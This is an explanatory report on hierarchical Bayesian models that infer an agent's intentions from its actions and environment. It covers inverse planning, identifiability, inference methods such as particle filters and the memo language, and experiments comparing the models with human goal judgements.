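# Hierarchical Bayesian Models of Intention: Inferring Intentions from Actions and Environment, and the Limits of Identifiability

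## Intentions as hidden causes of action: the background

Hierarchical Bayesian models of intention are statistical models of how an observer can infer an agent's intention from its actions and situation. They treat the intention as a hidden cause of the action. Inferring the intention is hard even in ordinary cases. Someone who raises a hand in the street could be hailing a taxi or swatting a wasp, as Press, Heyes and Kilner (2010) point out in *Learning to understand others' actions*. The movement alone does not settle which, but a taxi or wasp in view would help, as would the person's facial expression.

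The ambiguity runs in both directions. In *'Obsessed with goals'*, Csibra and Gergely (2007) describe a friend pouring water from a bottle into a cup. The friend may want to fill the cup, empty the bottle, cool the cup, measure the water or have a drink, and perhaps nothing in the pouring itself favours one of these. A person who means to make coffee, in turn, can take the water from a tap or a bottle and heat it in a kettle or on the hob, and can carry out each of those steps in many ways. Csibra and Gergely call both of these inverse problems, meaning that the available information does not constrain the answer enough for anyone to deduce it. Seeing shapes is also an inverse problem, since infinitely many arrangements of solid objects would produce the same image on the retina. People still see shapes correctly most of the time, partly because their vision relies on the assumption that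 light comes from above, which is true outdoors. Inferring intentions also requires an assumption, for instance that people take efficient routes to what they want, and the inference is only as reliable as that assumption.

### Intention, goal, desire and belief

Researchers use the word "intention" for several different things. In this report, an intention is a commitment to an aim and to a way of pursuing it. It differs from a belief, a desire and a goal. A belief is something the agent takes to be true, such as that the taxi is free. A desire is anything the agent wants, including things the agent will never act on. A goal is a state of the world that a model assumes the agent is trying to bring about. A woman at the kerb may want to be home and also want another drink, but she has an intention once she has settled on going home by taxi.

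Ordinary speakers distinguish desire from intention in much the same way. In the opening example of Malle and Knobe (2001), *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, Brian talks to friends about marriage and writes about it in his diary, and Lisa wonders whether he merely wishes to propose to her or has decided to. Malle and Knobe suggest that people tell the two apart by the content of the attitude, its role in reasoning and the degree of commitment. On content, people can want anything but intend only their own actions. In a sample of press text, what followed verbs such as "intend" and "plan" referred to the agent in 98 per cent of cases, against 63 per cent for "want", "wish" and "hope". Role in reasoning also affected which verbs people chose. When students read that Carl had a motive for looking generous, "so he" (blank) "to make a large charity donation", 97 per cent filled the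 blank with an intention verb. Only 43 per cent did so when the sentence added that Carl knew little about charities, a detail suggesting that he was still deliberating. These results are evidence about a shared concept of intention, and Malle and Knobe deliberately leave aside what intentions really are.

In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), the philosopher Michael Bratman argues that people are planning creatures who settle in advance on what to do, sometimes choosing between equally attractive options, and then use the plan to coordinate what they do later. Someone can reasonably want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing there isn't time for both, but it would be irrational to intend both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) sets out Bratman's fuller theory, in which even a person's strongest desire is not an intention, because it need not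 involve any commitment to act. On this theory, an intention controls conduct, resists reconsideration and prompts further reasoning about means. Some philosophers disagree and still try to explain intentions in terms of desires and beliefs, while followers of Elizabeth Anscombe hold that to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it, rather than to be in a separate mental state.

Most of the models leave out commitment. The "intention" they infer is a goal or a set of rewards. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe described the observer's task as inferring "an agent's intentions", but the hidden variable in their equations is a goal. Some of their goals include a place the agent wants to pass through on the way, which captures a little of the "way of pursuing it", but nothing in the model makes the agent stick to its choice. Press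 and colleagues instead use "intention" for the long-term outcome a person wants and "goals" for the intermediate outcomes that lead to it.

Some evidence suggests that the omission matters. In *Intention beyond desire* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), 50 students had to steer a hungry figure across a grid to either of two equally distant restaurants in as few steps as possible. In the last trial, as soon as a student's move revealed which restaurant they had chosen, the program pushed the figure back so that the other restaurant was nearer. Thirty-five of the 50 still went to their original choice. A standard reward-driven model, run 50 times on the same task, never did. A modeller could probably reproduce the students' behaviour without any notion of commitment by adding a memory of the earlier choice and a penalty for abandoning it. The result is therefore evidence against the usual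 reward functions more than against reward functions in general. Two experiments in *People Expect Others to Plan with Consistency to Intention* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) suggest that people also expect others with conflicting desires to plan consistently with their intentions.

### The working parts, in words

Bayes' rule is a way to revise probabilities in light of data. It combines the prior, the probability of each hypothesis before seeing the data, with the likelihood, the probability of the data if that hypothesis is true. Multiplying the two for each hypothesis and rescaling the results so that they add up to one gives the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis given the data.

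This example uses invented numbers and assumes only two possible intentions behind the raised hand, hailing and swatting. When a taxi is approaching, the prior is 80 per cent for hailing and 20 per cent for swatting. The arm goes up and stays up, which people do half the time when hailing and a tenth of the time when swatting. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.40 for hailing and 0.02 for swatting, so the posterior for hailing is about 95 per cent. If there is a wasp instead of a taxi and the prior for hailing drops to 10 per cent, the same movement gives a posterior for hailing of only about 36 per cent.

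The likelihoods come from a generative model, which describes how hidden causes produce what the observer sees. It might specify, for example, that a person who wants a taxi and sees one coming raises an arm and holds it there. Inference runs the model backwards, from what the observer sees to the hidden causes. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare this with vision, which researchers often describe as computer graphics in reverse. Inverse planning likewise infers goals or beliefs by inverting a model of how an agent plans.

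A model is hierarchical when higher-level unknowns set the priors for lower-level ones. For example, a woman's lasting preference for taxis over buses raises the prior probability that she is looking for a taxi today. In 2009, Baker and colleagues sketched such a scheme, in which general preferences and knowledge carry over between situations, while particular goals and beliefs are specific to each. The models they tested are simpler and assume that the agent can see its whole environment. Press and colleagues describe a hierarchy that extends to bodily movement, in which an expectation about the intention yields expectations about intermediate goals, which in turn yield expectations about how the hand will move.

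Most of the models predict what an agent would do in pursuit of a goal by describing its situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which specifies the possible states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and the rewards. In Baker and colleagues' golf example, the state is the current hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball. An action is a choice of club and type of shot, the probabilities reflect uncertainty about where a difficult shot will land, and each stroke has a reward of −1.

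A golfer's reward function specifies how much she values each action in each state. Her policy is the rule, or the set of probabilities, by which she chooses actions, such as taking the sand wedge from a bunker nine times out of ten. The planner maps a reward function to a policy, and it includes the agent's biases and errors. Two golfers who both want a low score will play differently if one of them habitually overrates her drive.

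Golfers do not always pick the best shot, so the models usually assume softmax choice, in which the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value). Better actions are more likely, but worse ones still happen. A higher β makes the agent favour better actions more strongly. If one shot is worth one stroke more than the only alternative, a player with β = 0 picks it 50 per cent of the time, a player with β = 1 about 73 per cent, and a player with β = 3 about 95 per cent.

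### What more data can settle

An observer can get an intention wrong for quite different reasons, and they call for different remedies.

Sometimes an intention is ambiguous only because the observer hasn't seen enough yet. In an example from Baker and colleagues, a head chef sends a line cook to fetch two raw eggs, which fits making a frittata and making a soufflé equally well. If the chef then has someone whip the whites separately, the soufflé becomes more likely.

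An observer's model is misspecified when its assumptions exclude the process that produced the data. For example, a man might walk the long way to the station every morning because he falsely believes the footbridge is closed. An observer whose model assumes he knows the bridge is open will infer that he wants to pass something on the longer road, perhaps a bakery. Each further morning makes the observer more confident in this mistaken explanation. Csibra and Gergely similarly warn that an observer who knows too little about the constraints on the actor or the situation may attribute the wrong goal.

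Sometimes two intentions can't be told apart, even with more data of the same kind. Suppose a camera films a street as far as the corner, and a café and a taxi rank stand side by side just beyond it. People heading for either place walk to the corner in the same way. The two goals are then observationally equivalent, meaning that each possible recording of this kind is equally probable under either goal. By Bayes' rule, the odds between them stay at their prior value however many recordings we collect, so any confidence in the café over the taxi rank comes from the prior alone.

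The recordings still rule out goals at the other end of the street, so the walker's goal is partially identified. The data narrow it to a set of hypotheses that fit equally well, but not to a single one. Under the model's assumptions, the goal would be identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind determined it uniquely. Adding a second camera beyond the corner would make it identifiable, so it makes little sense to call a goal identifiable without saying from what data.

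Other equivalences remain no matter how much behavior we observe. In a softmax model, doubling all the rewards and halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged. Someone who cares a great deal and chooses erratically therefore behaves just like someone who cares half as much and chooses more consistently. Whether there is then any fact about how much the person cares is a separate, philosophical question.

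### Where the models came from

The idea that observers understand behaviour by assuming it is rational predates the mathematical models. Daniel Dennett's *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) defines the stance as a strategy of attributing beliefs and desires to a system, then predicting that it will do whatever would be rational for an agent who had them. Any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts successfully counts as an intentional system, regardless of its internal workings.

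In *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003), the developmental psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra argue that infants begin with a simpler way of explaining actions. They propose that one-year-olds take a teleological stance, which relates an action to a goal state and the constraints of the situation without referring to anyone's mind. The stance connects these three elements through the principle that actions reach goals by the most efficient means available.

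*The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) summarises their best-known evidence, which comes from an animation. Infants watched a small circle repeatedly jump over a rectangle to reach a large circle. The experimenters then removed the rectangle. Infants of nine and twelve months looked longer when the small circle kept jumping than when it took the new straight path, and longer looking usually indicates that an infant did not expect something. A comparison group had seen the circle make the same jump with no obstacle in its way, and those infants looked equally at both paths. This makes it hard to attribute the result to a general dislike of needless jumping. Csibra and Gergely concede that they cannot rule out that the infants attributed mental states. They propose that children later turn goal states into desires and constraints into beliefs,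 which lets them explain why a person acts on a false belief.

Researchers in artificial intelligence had studied the problem earlier as plan recognition. Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson (1978), in *The plan recognition problem*, presented BELIEVER, a psychological theory of how observers infer an actor's goal and organise the actions into a plan. Kautz (1991) described plan recognition as the inverse of constructing a plan, and complained that nearly all the work on it dealt with particular kinds of recognition in particular domains. The Bayesian models joined these lines of work. In the 2005 paper, Baker and colleagues objected that Gergely and Csibra's account was purely deductive and did not allow for degrees of confidence. Probabilistic plan recognition did, but it typically stored what agents do in each state, which is of little use once the layout of the environment changes. Their own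 model kept the assumption that agents plan efficiently and made the inference probabilistic. Goodman and colleagues published a related formal account in 2006, and the 2009 paper recast Gergely and Csibra's scheme of environment, goal and action as planning in an MDP.

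## The formal model linking environment, intention and action

The generative model of an agent's actions usually has several levels. The example of the woman who prefers taxis to buses shows how they fit together.

### From a population to a single step

The top level of the model is population tendencies, α, which describe how preferences vary between people. In one city, some people might always take taxis and almost everyone else always take buses, while in another, almost everyone might mix the two. The next level is one agent's lasting preference, θ. If the woman's θ for taxis is 0.7, she sets out to take one on about seven trips in ten. Her goal, g, such as getting into a taxi tonight, belongs to a single episode. Her plan, π, is her way of reaching the goal, and in most models it is a policy. The lowest level is her actions, a, which the observer sees.

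The environment, e, affects three of these levels, because it limits which goals are available, which plans would work and what each action does. The softmax parameter β also matters, since it sets how closely the woman's policy follows the best route. Multiplying everything together gives the joint probability, which is the probability of one complete account of the agent:

P(α, θ, β, g, π, a | e) = P(α) × P(θ | α) × P(β) × P(g | θ, e) × P(π | g, β, e) × P(a | π, e)

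If the observer watches several episodes, the last three factors appear once for each episode, while α, θ and β stay the same throughout. These shared values allow earlier episodes to affect how the observer interprets later ones.

The formula also makes assumptions through what it leaves out. The preference θ does not appear in the factor for the plan, so once the woman has decided to take a taxi, how much she generally likes taxis does not affect how she walks to the rank. This assumption makes the modeller's work easier, but it is probably false for some people, who hurry towards things they like.

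The last factor, P(a | π, e), is a product over steps. The term for each step is the probability that the policy gives to the action in the current state, multiplied by the probability that the action leads to the next state. To compute the policy, the modeller must assign a cost to each action. In the mazes of Baker and colleagues, a straight step has a cost of 1 and a diagonal step a cost of √2 until the agent reaches its goal. Standing still also has a cost of 1, so the agent gains nothing by waiting. The value of a step, Q, is minus the cost of getting to the goal by way of that step, and the agent takes the step with probability proportional to exp(β × Q).

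The levels described above form a hierarchy of priors. Researchers on goal recognition also use "hierarchical" for plans that break down into tasks and subtasks, as making coffee includes boiling water. A model can be hierarchical in either sense without the other. According to *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026), most probabilistic methods based on planning ignore the task structure and treat a plan as a flat series of actions. The paper's framework keeps this structure while computing posterior probabilities for goals.

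### Running the model backwards

To get from the joint probability to the goal, the observer sums over the other unknowns. Summing over plans gives the likelihood of each goal:

P(a | g, e) = sum over π of P(π | g, e) × P(a | π, e)

where P(π | g, e) already averages over β. Averaging P(g | θ, e) over the possible preferences gives the prior, P(g | e). The product of likelihood and prior is the probability that the agent has this goal and also acts as it did. Dividing by the total for all goals gives the posterior:

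P(goal | actions, environment) = P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment) / P(actions | environment)

The denominator is the same for every goal and so has no effect on the odds between them. Baker and colleagues therefore write the rule as a proportion:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The environment appears in both terms on the right. It belongs in the likelihood because the efficiency of a route depends on the obstacles, and in the prior because it limits which goals are possible. For example, a person can head for a taxi rank only if the street has one.

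The same quantities also predict what the agent will do next. Each goal implies some probability for the next actions, and the observer weights these by how probable each goal now is:

P(next actions | actions, environment) = sum over goals of P(next actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | actions, environment)

This assumes that the agent keeps its goal and that the earlier actions are informative only because they reveal the goal. *Goal-Based Imitation as Probabilistic Inference over Graphical Models*, by Verma and Rao, is an early use of the idea. In it, one simulated agent imitates another, the teacher, in a small maze with three possible goals. While the imitator is unsure of the teacher's goal, it picks its next move by weighting its policy for each goal by that goal's probability, so it can keep making progress while the teacher is out of sight. The imitator uses its own learned policies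 in place of the teacher's, which works only so far as the two would act alike.

### A wall, with and without a gap

Suppose a long wall stands between an agent and two goals. Goal A is near one end of the wall, and goal B is behind its middle. The agent walks around the end near A, and an observer wants to know which goal it is heading for. This example simplifies one of Baker and colleagues' mazes and uses invented numbers.

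If the wall is solid, an agent heading for either goal has to go around. Let the probability of doing so be 0.95 in both cases, leaving 0.05 for turning back or standing still. With an even prior, the posterior for A is

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.50

so the observer has learned nothing about the goal. Now put a gap in the middle of the wall. An agent heading for A still usually goes around, with probability 0.90, but one heading for B would usually take the short cut and goes around with probability only 0.20. The same walk now gives

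0.5 × 0.90 / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.82

What the agent did is identical in the two cases. The difference comes entirely from what it could have done instead.

Sometimes the observer cannot see whether the wall has a gap. Suppose the agent can, and that the probability of a gap is 0.5 whatever the goal. The probability of going around is then the average over the two kinds of wall: 0.925 for A (halfway between 0.95 and 0.90) and 0.575 for B (halfway between 0.95 and 0.20). The posterior for A is 0.925 / (0.925 + 0.575), or about 0.62.

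The walk is also evidence about the wall. Agents go around more often when there is no gap, so seeing the agent go around lowers the probability of a gap from 0.50 to 0.37. Weighting the two posteriors, 0.50 and 0.82, by 0.63 and 0.37 respectively gives 0.62 again. Weighting them equally would give 0.66, which is wrong because it ignores what the walk reveals about the wall.

This is why nobody can compute P(intention | action) from the action alone. An observer who tries still averages over some set of environments, perhaps without having considered which ones, and that average will mislead her when the actual environment is unusual.

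*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) applies the same calculation to a more complex puzzle. A player collects keys from closed boxes to unlock doors and reach one of four gems. Only the player knows what is in the boxes, so the observer has to infer the goal and the contents together. If the player needs a blue key and walks straight past box 1, that box probably doesn't contain one.

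In practice the likelihoods come from a planner. Under softmax choice, the ratio between the probabilities of two routes is exp(β × the difference in their values). In the earlier example of the wall with a gap, suppose that 5 per cent of agents take neither route. Agents heading for A go around 18 times as often as they go through (0.90 against 0.05), so with β = 1, going around saves them about 2.9 steps. For B, going through is 3.75 times as common as going around (0.75 against 0.20), a saving of about 1.3 steps. If we double β and hold everything else fixed, including the 5 per cent, the posterior for A after the agent goes around rises from 0.82 to 0.94. At β = 0 it falls to 0.50. How much the observer learns from the detour therefore depends heavily on how efficient she takes the agent to be, which is a reason to infer β from the agent's behaviour too.

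### Learning a preference from earlier episodes

An even prior makes sense for a stranger. Suppose instead that the observer has watched this agent in ten earlier episodes and knows that it went to A in eight of them. If she began with a uniform prior on θ, treating every preference between "never A" and "always A" as equally probable, the new probability of A is

(8 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 0.75

The uniform prior has the same effect as one imaginary visit to each goal, and this is where the extra 1 and 2 come from. With 0.75 as the prior for today's goal, the three versions of the wall give these results:

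| Wall | P(around), goal A | P(around), goal B | P(A), even prior | P(A), prior of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Gap | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Observer cannot see | 0.925 | 0.575 | 0.62 | 0.83 |

With the solid wall, the observer ends up 75 per cent confident in A, but as with the café and the taxi rank, that confidence comes entirely from the prior and not from today's walk. Someone who saw only the final figure could easily think it was inferred from the agent's behaviour.

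The observer also uses today's episode to update their estimate of the agent's lasting preference. After the walk around the wall with a gap, the prior for A in the next episode rises from 0.75 to 0.76. It would have risen to 0.77 if the observer had seen the agent arrive at A. After the walk around the solid wall, it stays at 0.75. An observer who started with the uniform prior and saw ten walks around solid walls, but never an arrival, would still assign A a probability of 0.50.

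The population level matters most when the observer has seen little of the agent, because how much she can infer from one observation then depends on what she has learned from other people. If she has watched many others and found that nearly all of them stick to one goal, she might start with a prior equivalent to a tenth of a visit to each of the two goals. A single visit to A would then raise the probability of another from 0.50 to 1.1/1.2, or 0.92. If she has found that nearly everyone mixes the two goals, the right prior might be equivalent to ten visits to each, and the same visit would raise the probability only to 11/21, or 0.52.

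Baker and colleagues also describe two-level models with a higher-level unknown other than preference: the kind of goal the agent has (fixed, changeable or reached through a subgoal), or whether the moving thing is an intentional agent at all.

### A hierarchical model of what infants expect

The Baby Intuitions Benchmark is a set of tests for computer models, based on findings about what infants expect of agents. Each episode presents a model with eight short animations of an agent moving around a grid, then a ninth that either fits the agent's earlier behaviour or doesn't. The episodes come in pairs that differ in the ninth animation. A model scores a point when it rates the expected ending as more plausible than the unexpected one, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

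*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) presents a model with most of the levels described above. Each agent has a preference θ over the objects and an efficiency β, both fixed for the whole episode. In each animation, the agent draws a goal according to θ and forms a softmax policy according to β. The policy produces a trajectory, the series of states and actions that the observer sees. The prior on θ is uniform, while the prior on β covers five values from 0.2 to 0.8 and mildly favours efficient agents. The population level consists only of these fixed priors, so observing one agent does not change the model's inferences about another.

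The model uses the same rule for the preference task as for the wall. If an agent has gone to the blue object eight times and never to the red one, the probability that it goes to blue next time is (8 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 0.90. The model's main measure of surprise is how much its probabilities for the goal change during the last animation. They change by at most 0.10 if the agent goes to blue again, and by up to 0.90 if it goes to red. When a different agent appears, the prediction returns to 0.50, so both choices are equally surprising.

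The model excludes objects that the agent cannot reach and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. An agent that prefers the blue object will therefore choose the red one when the blue one is walled off. The efficiency parameter, β, accounts for another finding, that infants get used to inefficient agents. After eight wandering paths the posterior favours low values of β, so a ninth is unsurprising. The model converts the shift in the goal, the shift in β and the improbability of the movements into three plausibility ratings and multiplies them, so one serious violation makes the whole animation implausible.

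The benchmark's designers had supplied three neural networks for comparison, two trained to imitate the agents' behaviour and one to predict the next frames of the video. The scores are percentages of pairs judged correctly:

| Task | What the observer should expect | Hierarchical model | Best of the three networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Efficient paths, unless the agent has been inefficient before | 96.0 | 88.8 |
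| Preference | The object the agent chose before | 99.7 | 48.3 |
| Multi-agent | Separate preferences for separate agents | 99.2 | 50.3 |
| Inaccessible goals | A reachable object over an unreachable one | 99.7 | 81.6 |
| Instrumental actions | Using a key to remove a barrier, when there is one in the way | 98.5 | 79.9 |

None of the networks did noticeably better than guessing on the two tasks about preferences, and one of the two imitators scored only 26.3 per cent on the preference task. Some networks did slightly better than the hierarchical model on a few subtasks, for example by 99.7 to 98.8 when there was no barrier to remove.

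The comparison is uneven, though. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave their model the objects' grid positions directly, along with the rules for moving and using keys. They also tuned its plausibility ratings on 220 synthetic episodes, because the benchmark's own training set has no examples of implausible behaviour. So the scores are good evidence that these levels, once in place, are enough to reproduce the expected judgements after only eight examples. They are little evidence of whether infants use such a model, or how anyone could learn one. It's also unclear how much each part contributes, since the 2022 paper leaves testing the model with each part removed in turn to future work.

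### Computing the posterior

The simplest method of inference is enumeration: listing every combination of unknowns and applying Bayes' rule to the whole list. The example of the wall with the hidden gap has four combinations, two goals times two kinds of wall. Ying and colleagues enumerate every pairing of a gem with a possible arrangement of keys. Each pairing starts with a weight equal to its prior, and after every move the program multiplies that weight by the probability of the move given the pairing. The result is exact, but the list grows quickly. Four gems and three boxes, where each box might be empty or hold a red or a blue key, already give 4 × 27 = 108 combinations.

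The program also needs a plan for each goal on the list. To calculate how probable a step is for someone who wants the red gem, it has to work out how that person would reach it, and then do the same for every other gem. Small environments allow short cuts. The Baby Intuitions model searches for the most efficient path only from the states the agent visited and their neighbours, and it sums out θ with an exact formula. In larger environments, solving the whole MDP for each goal becomes impractical. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) tried value iteration, the standard method, which repeatedly updates the value of every state. On many of their problems it had not converged after a million iterations.

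They instead assume that the agent doesn't work out a complete plan either. The simulated agent searches up to a randomly drawn number of states, then follows the partial plan it has found. It plans again only when that plan runs out or it reaches a state the plan did not cover. This saves computation because the observer needs to extend a hypothetical plan only when the agent would. The model also allows for planning mistakes. An agent might use its only key on the nearest door and then find that it needed the key for another one, but the observer can still work out which gem it wanted.

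Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, citing Bratman, call these partial plans intentions, and they are closer to a commitment to a way of pursuing an aim than anything in an ordinary policy. The agent's commitment to the goal itself is cruder, because the model draws the goal once and never changes it. An agent pushed off course would therefore find a new route to the same place. Most of the students in Cheng and colleagues' restaurant experiment did the same, but this model could not explain why the others switched goals.

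Even short plans allow far too many possible sequences to enumerate. A particle filter approximates the posterior with a limited number of guesses, called particles, each consisting of a goal and a plan. In the example of the wall with a gap, the program might start with 100 particles, 50 for each goal. When the agent goes around, each A particle gets a weight of 0.90 and each B particle a weight of 0.20. The A particles then have 45 of the total weight of 55, or about 0.82, which matches the exact calculation. The program can then resample by drawing 100 new particles in proportion to the weights, and about 82 of them will be for A. As the agent moves on, the program extends each particle's plan where necessary and reweights the particle.

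Resampling concentrates computation on promising guesses, but it can also eliminate the true goal if the agent's early actions are misleading. The 2020 program therefore includes a rejuvenation step, which sometimes proposes a goal near the agent's current position, or a new plan from the point where the old one stopped matching the agent's path.

The particle filter can take far less computing time than value iteration. In a maze of doors, keys and gems with about 100,000 states, it took 0.86 seconds per step on average, against 154 seconds for a version of value iteration that samples states at random. On a computer-security problem with 20 possible goals and about 10³⁰ states, value iteration took five hours to prepare and still did no better than guessing, while the particle filter ranked the true goal first 87 per cent of the time three quarters of the way through each attack. On a taxi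 problem with only 125 states, however, value iteration was about 16 times faster and, at the same stage, was right in 92 per cent of cases, against 67 per cent for the particle filter.

All of this assumes a given list of possible goals. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) consider an observer who has to guess which word an agent is spelling by stacking lettered blocks. If planning is limited at each step, the computation needed for exact inference is proportional to the number of goals times the planning limit times the number of steps. The number of goals can be large, since nine to eleven blocks can spell about 150 to 800 English words.

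Their program instead keeps between 2 and 50 particles and generates new candidates from what the agent has built so far. If the agent puts an I on top of N and K, the program proposes "pink". If the agent then puts a T on the P, "pink" loses most of its weight, because an agent spelling that word would not cover a letter it needs. The program also divides each new candidate's weight by the probability of having proposed it, so that a word gains no extra weight from being more likely to be proposed.

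### Writing the models as programs

Models of this kind used to take weeks to write and sometimes days to run, according to MIT's *memo Helps Researchers Model How Minds Think About Other Minds*. The difficulty is worst when one agent reasons about another, because each possible state of the world is then paired with many states that someone might imagine. *A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced memo, a programming language for such models. Its basic commands include "thinks", "knows", "chooses" and "observes".

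The hidden-gap example would take only a few lines of code. The observer gives even odds that there is a gap and assumes that the agent knows whether there is one. The observer also assumes that the agent chooses a goal and then a route, with probabilities that depend on the value of each route. Given the observed route, the program returns the probability of goal A. The modeller doesn't write out Bayes' rule, because the language applies it automatically.

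Memo works by enumeration, arranged so that a graphics processor can evaluate many combinations at once. The *memo* project page reports models that run at least 3,000 times faster. The language still handles only finite sets of hypotheses, so a modeller has to divide a continuous quantity into small intervals or cut off an infinite list. For particle filters, the developers recommend another language, Gen, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used for theirs.

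Memo also rejects programs in which an agent has impossible knowledge. In an example from *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026), Zoe wants to meet Ali at a bar but doesn't know which one he will choose. A natural-looking program in an older language, WebPPL, makes it almost certain that they meet, because it lets Zoe adjust her choice to Ali's as if she already knew it. Memo will not run the equivalent program until the modeller has Zoe choose based on what she expects.

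The 2026 paper goes further and proposes that memo itself is a model of an ordinary adult's theory of mind, the general understanding that people apply to each new situation. A hierarchical Bayesian model can generate many specific models from one set of general principles, but it has no natural way to represent Zoe's inference about Ali's inference. Individual programs can represent nested reasoning, but each covers only one situation. On this view, a language has both advantages because people can write unlimited programs with its fixed rules.

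The proposal also separates knowledge of minds from knowledge of the environment, which the equations in this section combine. One of the paper's examples uses an animation made for infants, in which an agent jumps over a spot that the viewer can't see. A physics simulator computes where each jump or walk would take the agent, and the memo code specifies that the agent knows whether there is a wall and prefers to spend less effort. Given the jump and the agent's goal, the program uses the link between environment, goal and action to infer something about the environment, namely that there is probably a wall.

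In another example, a large language model supplies the facts. Travis lives in San Diego, looks up which University of California campus his friend Rachel attends, and buys a plane ticket. The task is to infer whether he thinks she is at Irvine. The language model wrote a memo program that included a table of how worthwhile it would be to drive, take the train or fly to each campus. With these values and β = 1, someone going to Berkeley would fly about 98 per cent of the time and someone going to Irvine about 0.2 per cent, so the ticket makes it very unlikely that Travis thinks Rachel is at Irvine. Memo does the Bayesian inference, but the accuracy of the answer depends on the values in the table.

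Chandra and colleagues say that earlier models could already make predictions like those in the wall example. The case for memo as a theory of the mind therefore rests on how simply it covers many situations and on which programs it forbids. So far, this is weaker support than a new prediction about what people will infer would provide.

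## Experiments on how people infer goals, subgoals and beliefs

To test whether these models describe how people judge intentions, researchers show people an agent's movements, ask what the agent wants or believes, and compare the answers with the models' probabilities. Much of this work follows the 2009 experiments of Baker and colleagues, who used the mazes described earlier and compared four assumptions an observer might make about goals.

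In the single-goal model, the agent keeps one goal until it reaches it. In the changing-goal model, it may switch goals after any action, with probability γ. In the subgoal model, it may want to pass through one other place first, with prior probability κ. The fourth, the last-movement heuristic, is a simpler rule under which the agent's goal is whatever it most recently moved towards.

### Judging a goal from part of a path

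In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot cross a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high. The instructions described the dot as an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked goals. Goals A and B were in the upper and lower right corners, while the position of C varied. A wall rose from the bottom edge, sometimes solid and sometimes with a gap in the middle. The animation paused partway, and the participants chose the most likely goal and rated the other two relative to it. The experiment used 99 stimuli.

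This table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the participants' average judgements in all three experiments. To avoid favouring models with more adjustable parameters, Baker and colleagues repeatedly fitted each model to some of the stimuli and tested it on the rest.

| Model | Experiment 1: current goal | Experiment 2: earlier goal | Experiment 3: future route |
|---|---|---|---|
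| Single goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goals | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last-movement heuristic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the heuristic scored 0.96, nearly as well as the best model. On most of the stimuli the dot was taking a shortest path to one goal, so its last step pointed to the same goal as the whole path did. The heuristic is the changing-goal model with γ set to 1. It ignores every step but the last, but it still uses the planner to work out how good that step was for each goal, given the walls. Its score therefore shows that earlier steps seldom mattered in these mazes, but not that people infer goals without a notion of planning.

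The models' predictions differ at the tenth and eleventh steps in mazes where the wall has a gap. Suppose the dot has gone around the wall although it could have gone through the gap. Its tenth step is equally consistent with A and B, so the heuristic gives them about equal ratings. The participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, presumably because an agent heading for B would have used the gap. If the eleventh step was also ambiguous, they still favoured A.

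If the eleventh step clearly led towards B, participants switched their judgement to B. The single-goal model did not, because it still counted the whole detour as evidence against B, and the subgoal model shifted only weakly towards B. Only the changing-goal model matched participants both when they relied on the earlier path and when they disregarded it. Trials of this kind account for all of the heuristic's large errors and most of those made by the single-goal and subgoal models.

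### Judging it in hindsight

In the second experiment, another 16 people watched each path to its end and then judged which goal the alien "had in mind" at an earlier, marked point. The single-goal and subgoal models predicted these judgments poorly because participants' answers varied along the path. Each model assigns one final goal to the whole path, so its prediction is the same wherever the marked point is.

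The task may have encouraged this. Asking what the alien had in mind at one point suggests that it could have had something else in mind at another. The instructions also said that scientists were not sure how the aliens decided where to go. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may have led people to assume a noisier agent, and that the task may have biased them towards seeing changes of goal.

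### Noise, a change of mind or an errand

The 2009 paper opens with a woman who is walking down a street, then stops, turns and runs back the other way. She might be behaving erratically on the way to a fixed destination (a low β), she might have changed her mind (a change of goal), or she might have gone there to post a letter and now be hurrying to her next task (a subgoal). A single detour may fit all three explanations.

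The single-goal model can explain a detour only as noise, and in the first experiment it fitted people's judgements best with β = 0.5. At that value, a step worth one unit more than another is only 1.6 times as likely. The changing-goal model fitted the same judgements best with β = 2.0, which makes the better step 7.4 times as likely. It could assume a more efficient agent because it could also explain detours as changes of goal. An estimate of how rational people take an agent to be therefore depends on which other explanations the model allows.

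The values also shift between experiments, with the changing-goal model's best β falling from 2.0 to 0.5 in the second experiment and its best γ rising from 0.25 to 0.65. Taken literally, these γ values give the agent about a 32 per cent chance of keeping its goal for four steps in the first experiment, and about 1.5 per cent in the second. It seems unlikely that the participants thought the aliens changed goals that often. A high γ also makes the model rely on steps close to the moment in question, so γ may partly measure how the participants weighed the evidence.

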